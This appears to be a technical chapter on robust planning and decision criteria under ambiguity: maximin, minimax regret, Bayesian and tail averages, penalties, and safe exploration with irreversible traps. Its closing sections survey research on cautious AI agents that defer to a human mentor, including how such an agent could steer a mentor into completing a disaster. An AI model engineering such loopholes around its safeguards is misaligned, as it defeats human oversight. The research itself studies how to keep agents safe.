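Conformal prediction turns any forecast into a set that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. The planner scores each held-out observation by its distance from its forecast and uses a high quantile of these scores as the radius. With 99 observations and a target of 95%, the radius is the 95th smallest score. The guarantee holds for any forecasting model, however poor, as long as the new and held-out observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

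Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Which Directions Matter?*, apply this to robust optimisation with many possible directions of error. Their method selects a few directions that matter for the decision, then sets the radius from held-out scores. Because the selection may depend on the data, they prove a guarantee that holds for every possible selection at once, which requires a higher quantile. For five directions out of 50, a miss rate of 10% and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires at least 919 held-out observations. If the planner uses separate data to select the directions, the ordinary conformal quantile works with as few as nine.

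A conformal set, however, contains outcomes rather than the probabilities of outcomes that a robust MDP's ambiguity set contains. If p is 1%, a set that contains only "home" includes the next state 99% of the time. It meets a 95% target, but a planner who relied on it would ignore the trap and expect a return of 40. Misses also accumulate, so at a miss rate of 5% per step, the chance of at least one exceeds one half after 14 steps. The coverage guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which may fail because a new policy changes which states the system visits.

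Other methods let the radius depend on the circumstances. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a neural network to predict stock returns and a second one to predict how large the radius should be that day. The training objective pushes the radius towards the 90% quantile of the forecast errors, penalises large radii and rewards good decisions. The test used 20 stocks over 515 trading days:

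| Method | Average radius | Annual return | Worst month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without robustness | – | −25.2% | −17.4% |
| Equal amounts of every stock | – | 6.9% | −7.3% |
| Same forecast, fixed radius | 35.4 | 27.5% | −7.1% |
| Same forecast, learned radius | 24.3 | 26.3% | −7.0% |

Learning the radius made almost no difference here, although robustness itself made a very large one. The learned radius was about 30% smaller on average. Guo presents this as less conservatism, but a smaller radius is only useful if it leads to better decisions, and the portfolio earned slightly less. The learned sets also contained the outcome only 76% of the time, against a target of 90%, because the training objective trades coverage for performance. When Guo removed the part of the objective that ties the radius to forecast errors, the average radius fell from 24.3 to 1.0, coverage dropped to zero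 and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses held-out data to change the shape and position of the set. Suppose a model predicts that demand will be below 100 units with 70% probability and below 120 units with 90% probability, but demand in the held-out data was below 120 only 70% of the time. The model's 70% level should then be 120, so the method moves outcomes of 100 up to 120. It corrects the other levels similarly and applies the corrections to all the distributions in the set.

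Without such a correction, the radius must be at least as large as the distance between the model and the truth, however much data the planner collects. Zhou and colleagues prove that their radius can shrink towards zero as the estimated corrections improve. In simulations and in a study of power outages, their method led to better decisions than ordinary Wasserstein sets, including sets around a retrained model. The gains were largest when the model had the wrong form, so retraining couldn't fix it.

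The proofs cover one-stage decisions that depend on a single uncertain number, such as demand, with a continuous distribution over a bounded range. In most of the MDPs described so far, the next state comes from a finite list with no natural order, so there are no percentiles for the method to correct. The method would fit better where one measured quantity drives the transitions, as demand does in stock-keeping, but the planner would still need independent held-out observations of that quantity in each context.

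## Is the worst case the right criterion?

Nearly all rules for choosing a set assume that the planner will maximise the worst case over it. In stay or venture, if p may be anything up to 20%, the worst-case criterion leads to staying. Other criteria can lead to the opposite decision with the same set.

### The case for maximin

The argument for maximin has four premises:

1. The planner has too little information to justify a single probability distribution over what may happen.
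2. The planner can still say which distributions are possible.
3. It is reasonable to prefer a bet with known odds to a similar bet with unknown odds.
4. A reasonable ranking of options also meets a few consistency conditions, and only a worst-case ranking does all of this.

The statistician Abraham Wald relied mainly on the first premise. In 1950 he wrote that minimising the largest expected loss (the same as maximin) seems reasonable in general if a prior distribution doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. This explains when a planner might need such a rule, but not why the planner should use the worst distribution instead of, say, the middle one.

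A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 supports the third premise. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. They typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A. No single probability fits these choices, because someone who is indifferent between the colours in urn B must think that each has a probability of 50%, which would make urn B as good as urn A.

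Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, supplied the fourth premise. They study preferences over acts, which assign a lottery over prizes to every possible state of the world. In planning, policies play the role of acts. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences meet five conditions:

- The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
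- Preferences are continuous, so no act is infinitely better than another.
- An act that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall.
- If f is better than g, it stays better when the person mixes both, in the same proportions, with the same sure outcome (certainty-independence).
- If f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).

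These conditions hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that

$$f \succsim g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

The set C is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts. The proof treats the value of an act as a function of its payoffs in the different states of the world:

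1. By certainty-independence, adding a sure amount to every payoff raises the value by that amount, and doubling every payoff doubles the value.
2. By uncertainty aversion, an even mixture of two acts is worth at least the average of their values.
3. A function with these properties is the lowest of a family of linear functions. Because better payoffs never lower the value, each linear function is an expectation under some probability distribution. These distributions generate C.

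The older independence axiom covers mixtures with any act, not just a sure outcome, and would reduce C to a single distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this axiom doesn't account for hedging. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour wins from urn B with probability 50% whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is safer than either bet. The coin toss between two doors worked the same way.

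The theorem shows that people who are averse to uncertainty, and who accept the other four conditions, rank acts by a worst case over some set. It can't show that anyone ought to be averse to uncertainty.

### Attitude or estimate

In the theorem, the set comes from the person's choices. Suppose someone considers a bet on either colour in urn B as good as a bet on an urn with 40 winning balls out of 100. The lowest probability of each colour in their set is then 40%, so the set runs from 40% to 60%. A second person with the same information may consider either bet as good as one on an urn with 50 winning balls, in which case their set contains only 50%. Neither is mistaken, because the width of the set reflects a person's attitude to unknown odds.

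One could find the set in the stay-or-venture example the same way. If the smallest safe return a planner would accept instead of venturing is 25, the highest p in the set is 3.2%, because venturing is worth 25 at that p. On this reading, the set describes the planner's preferences, so it makes no sense to ask whether it has 95% coverage.

On the statistical reading, the set is an estimate containing the models that the data have not ruled out, and it can be wrong. Gilboa and Schmeidler present the set, C, mainly as an extension of Bayesian belief. But they also mention the statistical reading, noting that their axioms imply Wald's rule if C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem.

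However, neither reading implies the other. The axioms guarantee that some set represents the planner's preferences, but not that it is the 95% confidence region. A planner could satisfy every axiom with a set half as wide. Coverage ensures that the robust value is a valid lower bound on the return, but not that the planner should choose the policy with the highest lower bound. The economist Klaus Nehring (2016) makes a related point about the theorem, arguing that formal inference from behaviour alone can't establish the motive or belief behind it.

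In practice, a radius usually depends on both the data and the user's attitude to uncertainty. After one fall in 100 ventures, the Bayesian planner ventured at a confidence level of 95% and stayed at 99%. The data determined the level at which the planner switched, but the user's attitude determined which level to choose.

### Remote possibilities

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975, in a critique of John Rawls's theory of justice. He imagined someone with a tedious, badly paid job in New York who is offered a far better one in Chicago but must fly there at once to take it. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however small that risk is. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a very unlikely event determine the choice, and pointed out that the same rule would stop people from crossing the street.

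A robust MDP avoids the simplest version of this problem because it takes the worst case over models, not outcomes. If every model in the set gives a crash a one-in-ten-million probability, the crash has little effect on the expected return.

But the objection also applies to unlikely models. Suppose a planner assigns a probability of 99.9% to p = 1% and 0.1% to p = 20%. Venturing is worth 33.6 on average, but if the uncertainty set includes both models, the planner stays and earns 20.

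Defenders of the worst-case rule can answer that the second model doesn't belong in the set. A 95% credible region would exclude it, and on the preference reading, someone who would happily venture doesn't have it in their set. On this view, the problem is mostly the choice of set rather than the rule. But within the set, the rule still ignores how plausible each model is.

### Sunk costs and unwanted information

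In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) reject the third premise. They argue that Ellsberg's choices look sensible only because the person chooses once, and that choosing this way leads to absurd behaviour when there are several steps.

They use another of Ellsberg's urns, with 120 balls. Of these, 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Ellsberg suggested that a reasonable person might rather bet on black than on red, yet rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Maximin agrees if the set contains every mix of red and yellow. With a prize of 10, the worst-case values are:

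| Winning colours | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Black | 3.3 |
| Red | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 3.3 |
| Red or yellow | 6.7 |

Now suppose the person can first pay for a side bet that yields 10 if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, they bet on black or red. With the side bet, the plan "bet on red" is better because it wins on red or yellow, whereas "bet on black" is better without it. But once the person knows that the ball isn't yellow, the side bet is worthless and the money spent on it is gone, so they face the same choice as if they had never bought it. A person who sticks to the plan is therefore choosing a colour based on a sunk cost.

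Suppose instead that a person can't commit to a plan. They own the side bet, learn that the ball isn't yellow, and update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The probability of black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of red is between 0 and 2/3, so they bet on black. This reduces the value of their plan from 6.7 to 3.3. If they foresee this, they will pay up to 3.3 not to learn whether the ball is yellow before they bet.

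Rectangularity removes both problems in this example. If nature chooses the probability of yellow separately from the probability of black given that the ball isn't yellow, the person prefers black with or without the side bet, and carries out the plan. However, the enlarged set includes an urn in which every ball is black, although the person knows that only 40 are. A bet on "red or yellow", which is known to have a two-in-three chance of winning, now has a worst-case value of 0. In the trader's problem, too, using a rectangular set to get consistency ruled out a hedge.

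Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that a set of distributions isn't a belief in the usual sense, because beliefs should change only in response to facts. This objection applies more to the preference reading than to the statistical one, since a confidence region changes only when the data change.

One explanation of Ellsberg's choices is that people apply a sensible habit where it doesn't belong. Outside the laboratory, the person who offers a bet often controls the odds, so it is wise to distrust unknown odds. Nobody is manipulating urn B, so distrusting it is a mistake. A planner working from data has more reason for distrust. Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value tends to favour plans whose values are overestimated (the optimiser's curse), so estimation errors work against the planner a little as an opponent would. This is a reason to discount the estimate, though not necessarily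 all the way to the worst case.

In a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* (2009), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler replied that it can be more rational to admit that one has no basis for a prior than to invent one. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledged that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. Nehring takes a middle position, arguing that a rational person wants a choice that holds up under different beliefs but has no general reason to avoid ambiguity itself. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's original criticism covers maximin and the penalty criteria described below, but not minimax regret.

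### Other criteria in stay or venture

The table compares only two policies, always staying and always venturing, for values of p from 0 to 20%. The averages assume all these values are equally likely. The last row instead starts from an estimate of 1% and has no fixed upper limit.

| Criterion | Venturing | Staying | Choice | What the planner must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 8.3 | 20 | stay | the set |
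| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 11.7 | 20 | venture | the set and the alternatives |
| Hurwicz | between 8.3 and 40 | 20 | venture if the weight on the best case is above 37% | the set and the weight |
| Bayesian average | 16.5 | 20 | stay | a prior |
| Average over the worst half of models | 10.6 | 20 | stay | a prior and the share |
| KL penalty | depends on the penalty rate | 20 | venture if the rate is above 7.0 | an estimate and the rate |

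The percentile criterion, satisficing and best-effort tie-breaking, which earlier sections covered, are further alternatives.

### Minimax regret

The regret of a policy under a model is the gap between its return and the best return possible under that model. The rule is to make the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P)\Big]$$

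Savage, whose axioms underlie the modern theory of expected utility, suggested the minimax regret criterion without endorsing it. In stay or venture, the regret from staying is largest when p is 0, where venturing would have earned 20 more. The regret from venturing is largest when p is 20%, where staying would have earned 11.7 more. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret therefore ventures.

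Minimax regret corrects one fault of maximin, which ignores the reward that caution gives up under the other models, but it can overcorrect. Suppose p may be anything up to 1. A maximin planner would stay still. The largest regret is 18 for venturing and 20 for staying still, so a minimax-regret planner ventures, which is reckless because venturing is the better policy over only about 5% of the range. Raising the upper limit on p can never change this choice, because venturing earns at least 2 and so its regret can't exceed 18.

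The favourable end of the set now affects the decision too. If the upper limit stays at 1 and the lower limit rises from 0 to 0.3%, the largest regret of staying falls to 17.8, and the planner stays. Few datasets could distinguish between those two lower limits.

Regret also depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose the upper limit is 20% again and there is a third policy, whose earnings rise steadily from 0 at p = 0 to 30 at p = 20%. The largest regret of venturing is now 21.7, because at p = 20% it earns 8.3 and the third policy earns 30. Staying still has a largest regret of 20, and the third policy has one of 40. Adding the third policy therefore makes the planner switch from venturing to staying, even though it doesn't choose the new policy.

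Xu and Mannor applied the criterion to MDPs with uncertain rewards in 2009, and Regan and Boutilier did the same in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Regan and Boutilier wanted to plan for users who can't put exact numbers on their preferences. Their program asks the user whether a particular reward is above some level, choosing rewards that matter to the current policy or to the policy that would beat it by the most.

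On 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the largest possible regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was then provably optimal, even though 68% of the original uncertainty about rewards remained. A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. The regret-based questions covered 12% of the rewards and brought regret close to zero within 200 questions, while questions based on the maximin policy covered 68%. Except at the start, the regret-based procedure even produced better worst-case returns than the maximin procedures, because its questions were more informative. Unlike a maximin value, minimax regret also limits how much any other policy could gain, so the user can use it to decide when to stop.

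The experiments left the transition probabilities fixed. When these are uncertain, regret is much harder to compute. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, begin with a Bellman equation for the regret of a policy under one known model. They work with costs, and with tasks that end on reaching a goal. In the notation used here, with rewards and discounting, the equation for a deterministic policy is

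$$\mathrm{reg}(s)=\Big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s))\Big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\mathrm{reg}(s')$$

V\*(s) is the best achievable value, and Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. The planner loses the difference between them by choosing a at this step. If p is 0, staying loses 1 at each step, and the discounted total loss is 20, as in the table.

Rigter and colleagues then let nature choose the model that maximises regret at each step, and claimed that this gives the exact answer for rectangular sets. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, withdrew the claim and called the method an approximation. V\* depends on the whole model, so if nature changes models between steps, the losses come from comparisons with different optimal policies and no longer add up to the regret under any one model.

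The method can reduce this error by making nature keep the same model for n steps. In a simulated medical problem with three treatments and 15 candidate models, the researchers divided each method's largest regret by that of the worst method:

| Steps with the same model | Relative regret | Relative regret on 100 new models | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 21 seconds |
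| 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 78 seconds |

The gains are smaller on new models, and the computation grows exponentially with n. Across the experiments, the method generally had a lower maximum regret than the maximin policy, as expected, since maximin is not designed to minimize regret.

Minimax regret often favours randomising. If the planner picks a policy at random at the start, with a 63% chance of always venturing and a 37% chance of always staying, the largest regret falls from 11.7 to 7.4.

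### A weight on the best case

Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that a decision maker should weigh the best case against the worst:

$$\alpha\,\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P)+(1-\alpha)\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P)$$

Here α is the planner's degree of optimism, and α = 0 gives maximin. In stay or venture, the planner ventures if α is above 37%, or above 47% if p may be anything up to 1. With α = ½, the rule always agrees with minimax regret in this problem. Staying always returns 20, so its largest regret is the best return of venturing minus 20, while the largest regret of venturing is 20 minus its worst return. Venturing has the smaller of these regrets exactly when the midpoint of its best and worst returns is above 20, which is also when the rule chooses it.

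The choice of α is at least explicit, but the data don't determine it. Its meaning also depends on where the planner applies it. If the planner mixes the best and worst cases at every step of the Bellman equation, α has to exceed 74% before the planner ventures. A weight of 50% then means planning for a 10% chance of falling every time, which in the long run is much closer to the worst case than to the best.

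### Averages over models

A Bayesian planner maximises the average return over a probability distribution on models:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[R(\pi,P)\big]$$

Every model now counts in proportion to its probability, which answers Harsanyi's objection. The decision depends on the prior instead of the radius, and with little data the prior can matter just as much. If all values of p from 0 to 20% are equally likely, venturing averages 16.5 and the planner stays. But a planner who knows only that p is between 0.1% and 20% could just as well use a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of p, so that p is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. Venturing then averages 28.3, and the planner ventures.

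Data reduce the problem. After one fall in 100 ventures, a planner who initially considered every p from 0 to 1 equally likely gets an average of 30.1 from venturing. But this average takes no special account of how uncertain the estimate is, and the planner may want some protection against the worse models.

The average over the worst share of models provides this. For a share β, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi,P)\;\big|\;R(\pi,P)\le q_\beta(\pi)\big]$$

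where $q_\beta(\pi)$ is the level that the return falls below with probability β. In finance this quantity is called the conditional value at risk. A share of 100% gives the Bayesian average, and as the share shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the worst case among models that the posterior allows.

With the same record of one fall in 100, the percentile criterion favoured venturing at the 95% level. The tail average also takes into account how bad the worst 5% of models are. Venturing scores only 19.3 on this measure, so the planner stays. The planner would venture if it averaged over the worst 7% or more.

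The average return over the worst share β of the posterior is also a worst case. It equals the lowest expected return over all reweightings of the models that multiply no model's posterior weight by more than 1/β. This fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, with a set of weightings that depends on the posterior and β, both of which the planner must choose.

Researchers often apply the tail average to individual runs too, so that it also reflects ordinary luck. If p is known to be 1%, the worst 5% of runs are mostly those that end within five steps, and they earn about 5.7 on average. A planner that cares only about those runs stays, even though it has no doubt about the model. Rigter notes that planning for the expected return under each model suits tasks that the planner repeats many times, like the catalogue firm's mailings.

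Applying the criterion repeatedly adds caution here too. Rigter describes a process with two fair coin flips and four possible final costs, the highest of which are 2 and 4. The average cost over the worst half of runs is 3. Taking the worst half separately at each flip gives 4, because this counts only the run in which both flips go badly.

### Penalties on distant models

In their work on economic policy, Hansen and Sargent replaced the sharp boundary of the set with a penalty, of the kind that Gotoh and colleagues also used. For a single row, with nominal probabilities q and next values v, the penalised worst case is

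$$\min_{p}\Big\{\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')+\lambda\,D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}=-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}q(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}$$

The penalty raises the total under models far from the estimate, so nature chooses such a model only if it does enough harm. A small λ keeps the penalty small even for distant models, which makes the planner cautious.

The earlier algorithm for KL sets fixed the radius and searched for λ. Fixing λ instead can give the same worst row in one state, but the results differ across states. Nature moves as far as a fixed radius allows in every state, even where the possible loss is small, whereas with a fixed λ it moves far only where that loss is large.

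Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini extended this in 2006 to a general penalty c(P) by weakening certainty-independence. The ranking of two acts still cannot depend on which sure outcome the person mixes in, but it can now depend on the proportions. Maximin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a still more general result, in which the penalty may also depend on the expected payoff. Under standard conditions, this more general form covers every ambiguity-averse preference.

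Because of the weaker axiom, scaling every reward by the same factor can change the planner's choice. Suppose the planner in stay or venture estimates p at 1% and applies the penalty at every step. With λ = 10, venturing is worth 23.2, so the planner ventures. If every reward doubles and λ stays the same, the planner stays, whereas a maximin planner makes the same choice in both cases. The planner ventures only if λ is above 7.0 with the original rewards, or above 14.1 with the doubled ones. The penalty rate therefore has to be in the same units as the rewards, and a planner who changes from dollars to cents has to multiply λ by 100.

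A penalty also changes the guarantee. The value of 23.2 isn't a lower bound on the return. Instead, the return under any model is at least 23.2 minus the total discounted penalty for that model:

| True p | Guaranteed return from venturing | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.2 | 33.6 |
| 5% | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 8.3 |

With a set that reaches 5%, the planner has a guarantee of 20.5 up to that point and none beyond it. The penalty's guarantee is weaker at 5% but declines gradually. But like a forward KL set, the penalty can't cover a trap with an estimated probability of zero.

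## Caution when mistakes cannot be undone

All of these criteria treat the data as fixed, but when a planner keeps acting, its actions also affect which data it gets next. Where there may be a trap, this can make excess caution permanent, because the planner may never collect the data that would show that an action it avoids is safe.

A set built for coverage narrows as observations accumulate, which normally corrects an overcautious start. In stay or venture, though, only venturing produces observations of the risk. Suppose a planner inherits a record of 55 ventures without a fall and guards against every chance of falling up to the 95% confidence limit. That limit is 5.30%, just above the 5.26% at which venturing stops being worthwhile, so the planner always stays and its record never grows. One more venture without a fall would have lowered the limit to 5.21% and changed the policy. If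 the true chance of falling is 1%, the planner permanently gives up 40% of the achievable return.

A planner that ventures learns nothing it can use, because a safe venture only confirms what it is already doing and a fall ends the run. Useful evidence has to come from other planners' runs or from bad but survivable experiences, and stay or venture has none of the latter. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after surviving a serious case of food poisoning.

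### Why optimism needs a way back

Many exploration algorithms use the same confidence sets but replace the minimum over models in the robust Bellman equation with a maximum, so the agent acts as if the most favourable model in the set were true. The agent does well if that model is roughly right, and otherwise its disappointing results rule out the overly favourable models. Pessimistic errors, however, can last because the agent never collects the evidence against them.

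Suppose a fall in stay or venture only leaves the planner without reward for 20 steps, after which it is home again. Over the long run, venturing is then better than staying if the chance of falling is below 5%. An optimistic planner will venture, and if the chance is really 20%, it will typically have fallen three times after 15 ventures, which is enough to reject 5% at the usual confidence level. By then it has earned 30 in 75 steps, when staying would have earned 75. If it stays from then on, it loses nothing more, so the average loss per step shrinks the longer it continues.

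Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. Their measure is total regret, the reward that the agent loses in its first T steps compared with an optimal policy. For S states and A actions, their algorithm's regret is at most about

$$D\,S\,\sqrt{A\,T}$$

up to constants and logarithms. D is the diameter of the MDP: from any state, some policy reaches any other state within D steps on average. The loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. But if there is a trap, no policy leads out of it, so D is infinite and the bound is empty.

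A better algorithm alone cannot fill this gap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions. In one environment, the first action earns a reward of 1 per step and the second leads to a permanent trap with no reward. In the other environment, the actions swap roles. If the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of them, whatever rule it uses. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

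One common definition of success overlooks irreversible mistakes because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. Inside a trap every action is equally useless, so an agent that has fallen in counts as optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that eventually become optimal in this sense in any environment, which requires them to keep trying everything. Under a mild assumption, the paper proves that a strong version of this optimality makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

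### What a clean record can establish

An agent that is still able to act has, by definition, never suffered a fatal accident. Its own record of such accidents therefore always contains zero events, and there is a simple rule for what zero events can show. If the chance of an accident is p, then n independent trials all pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, and the approximation is the "rule of three":

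$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 100 clean trials the exact limit is 2.95%, close to the rule's 3%. Even after ten it is 26%, not far from the rule's 30%.

The more harm a mistake does, the more trials an agent needs to show that the risk is worth taking. In stay or venture, a venture gains 1 and a fall loses 19, so p must be below 1/19, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes 56 ventures without a fall. If a fall lost a million times what a venture gains, it would take about three million. An agent also can't collect this evidence safely. If p is 1/19, an agent that sets out to make 56 ventures has about a 95% chance of falling before the end. This matches the confidence level because the test rejects a value of p only if an agent would have been unlikely to survive the test at that value.

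Outside information can matter more than the observed data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The old agent causes such a reaction in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the old risk, and lowering the limit to 0.15% would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction. From the same data, a Bayesian who initially expects the old rate and sees a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75% gets an upper limit of 0.11%, 16 times lower than the rule-of-three limit. Priors that statisticians regard as neutral also give different limits, from 1.8% to almost zero.

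Winkler and colleagues also warn that a high estimate isn't always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The chance that she had the disorder is below 2% if the rule of three is used as a "conservative" false-positive rate, but 5.3% under their best estimate of that rate. They recommend reporting the whole distribution instead of a worst case. A maximin planner avoids this particular mistake if it receives the whole range, because it then evaluates each plan at whichever end of the range does that plan more harm.

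### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that the robust MDPs of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui require approximate knowledge of every transition probability, which an agent can get only by visiting the failures it should avoid. This is a little too strong, because under some measures of distance between models, the worst case can include outcomes that have never occurred. Even then, someone must have included the failure as a state in the model.

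Their own agent does without a list of states. Its world-models may depend on the entire history, so it never has to see the same situation twice. The agent begins with a prior over a countable collection of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by their current probability, and keep the most probable ones until together they hold more than a share β of the agent's belief.
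2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models kept:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

3. Draw one world-model at random from the agent's beliefs, and one model of how the mentor behaves. Compute the value of following that mentor in that world.
4. If this value exceeds the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random positive margin, let the mentor choose the action. Also do so if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

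The mentor can be a person or a policy that people already trust. Suppose the agent has five world-models, with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. With β = 0.9 it keeps the first three, and with β = 0.97 it keeps the first four. If only the fourth model predicts disaster after some new action, the agent may take that action with β = 0.9 but won't with β = 0.97. The set is like a credible region, but it consists of complete models, so the worst case can't combine one model's worst prediction with another's.

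Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the world-models, that the true mentor is among the mentor-models, and that true rewards lie between some small positive number and 1, although the agent considers zero possible. They then prove three results:

- With probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually is at least as high as the mentor's, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero.
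- With probability 1, the chance that the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero.
- For any event E in a suitable class, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E goes to zero as β approaches 1. Either the mentor causes it first, or it never happens.

The first result says nothing about how long matching the mentor takes. It also compares the two from the agent's current position, so an agent that had ruined its prospects would only have to do as well as a mentor who took over in the ruins. The protection against ruin has to come from the third result, which holds even if nobody can describe E in advance. Its proof relies on the same lack of evidence that kept the planner with 55 ventures at home:

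1. For each event E, the collection includes a twin of the true world. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, and after that it predicts zero reward forever.
2. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can separate the twin from the true world. The ratio of their probabilities, $c_E$, never changes.
3. The probability of the true world rarely falls far below its starting value $w(\mu)$. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of that value, for example, is at most 1%.
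4. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays in the set, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero.
5. The agent then chooses an action with a positive worst-case value. If there is none, it defers to the mentor.

The class of events depends on how much computation the world-models may use, because the twin has to check at every step whether E has happened.

### Which β to use

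The proof gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes E first:

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

To keep the risk below δ, the designer needs 1 − β to be at most $\delta\,c_E\,w(\mu)$, where $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the twin. The designer doesn't know this probability because it depends on which world is the true one.

β may have to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description. If the true world takes 100 bits to describe and the event takes another 20, the twin's prior probability is about 10⁻³⁶. Keeping the risk to 1% then requires 1 − β to be below 10⁻³⁸. Cohen and Hutter answer that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time and use its updated beliefs as the prior, which could make $w(\mu)$ large. This helps a great deal, but watching can't raise the ratio $c_E$,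 which stays the same until the event happens. The first positive reward after the event then rules the twin out. Even if $w(\mu)$ were close to 1, 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻⁸. A conventional value like 95% gives no guarantee in either case. The theorem shows that some β makes the agent cautious enough, but it doesn't give the designer a way to find that β.

A very high β also has a drawback. The agent cannot tell harmful new events from harmless ones, so it treats every sufficiently simple event that hasn't happened yet as a possible end to all reward. It won't risk causing such an event until the mentor has set a precedent.

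Without a mentor, the agent's behaviour in step 5 of the proof is undefined. If every action has a worst-case value of zero, all policies tie under maximin, and the agent might pick one that causes the disaster. Someone has to specify a safe default, which may not be inaction, because for a pilot or a surgeon, doing nothing can be the unprecedented event. The agent would also lose the mentor's demonstrations of which new actions are worth taking.

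A further limit is that the guarantee covers only the last step towards an event, not the steps that led up to it. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin at every step and earns 1 for heads and ½ for tails. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half at every β, so an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the coin isn't fair. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause this event. For β close to 1, the third result implies that the agent is unlikely to choose the toss that makes the observer 99% sure, so the mentor usually must. Similarly, the agent might create a situation in which a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone completes one.

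### A penalty in place of a worst case

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar results from an agent with no ambiguity set. The agent maximises its expected value under a single prior, but the prior allows rewards as low as −L, while true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that trying anything new could lose it far more than it could gain. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1.

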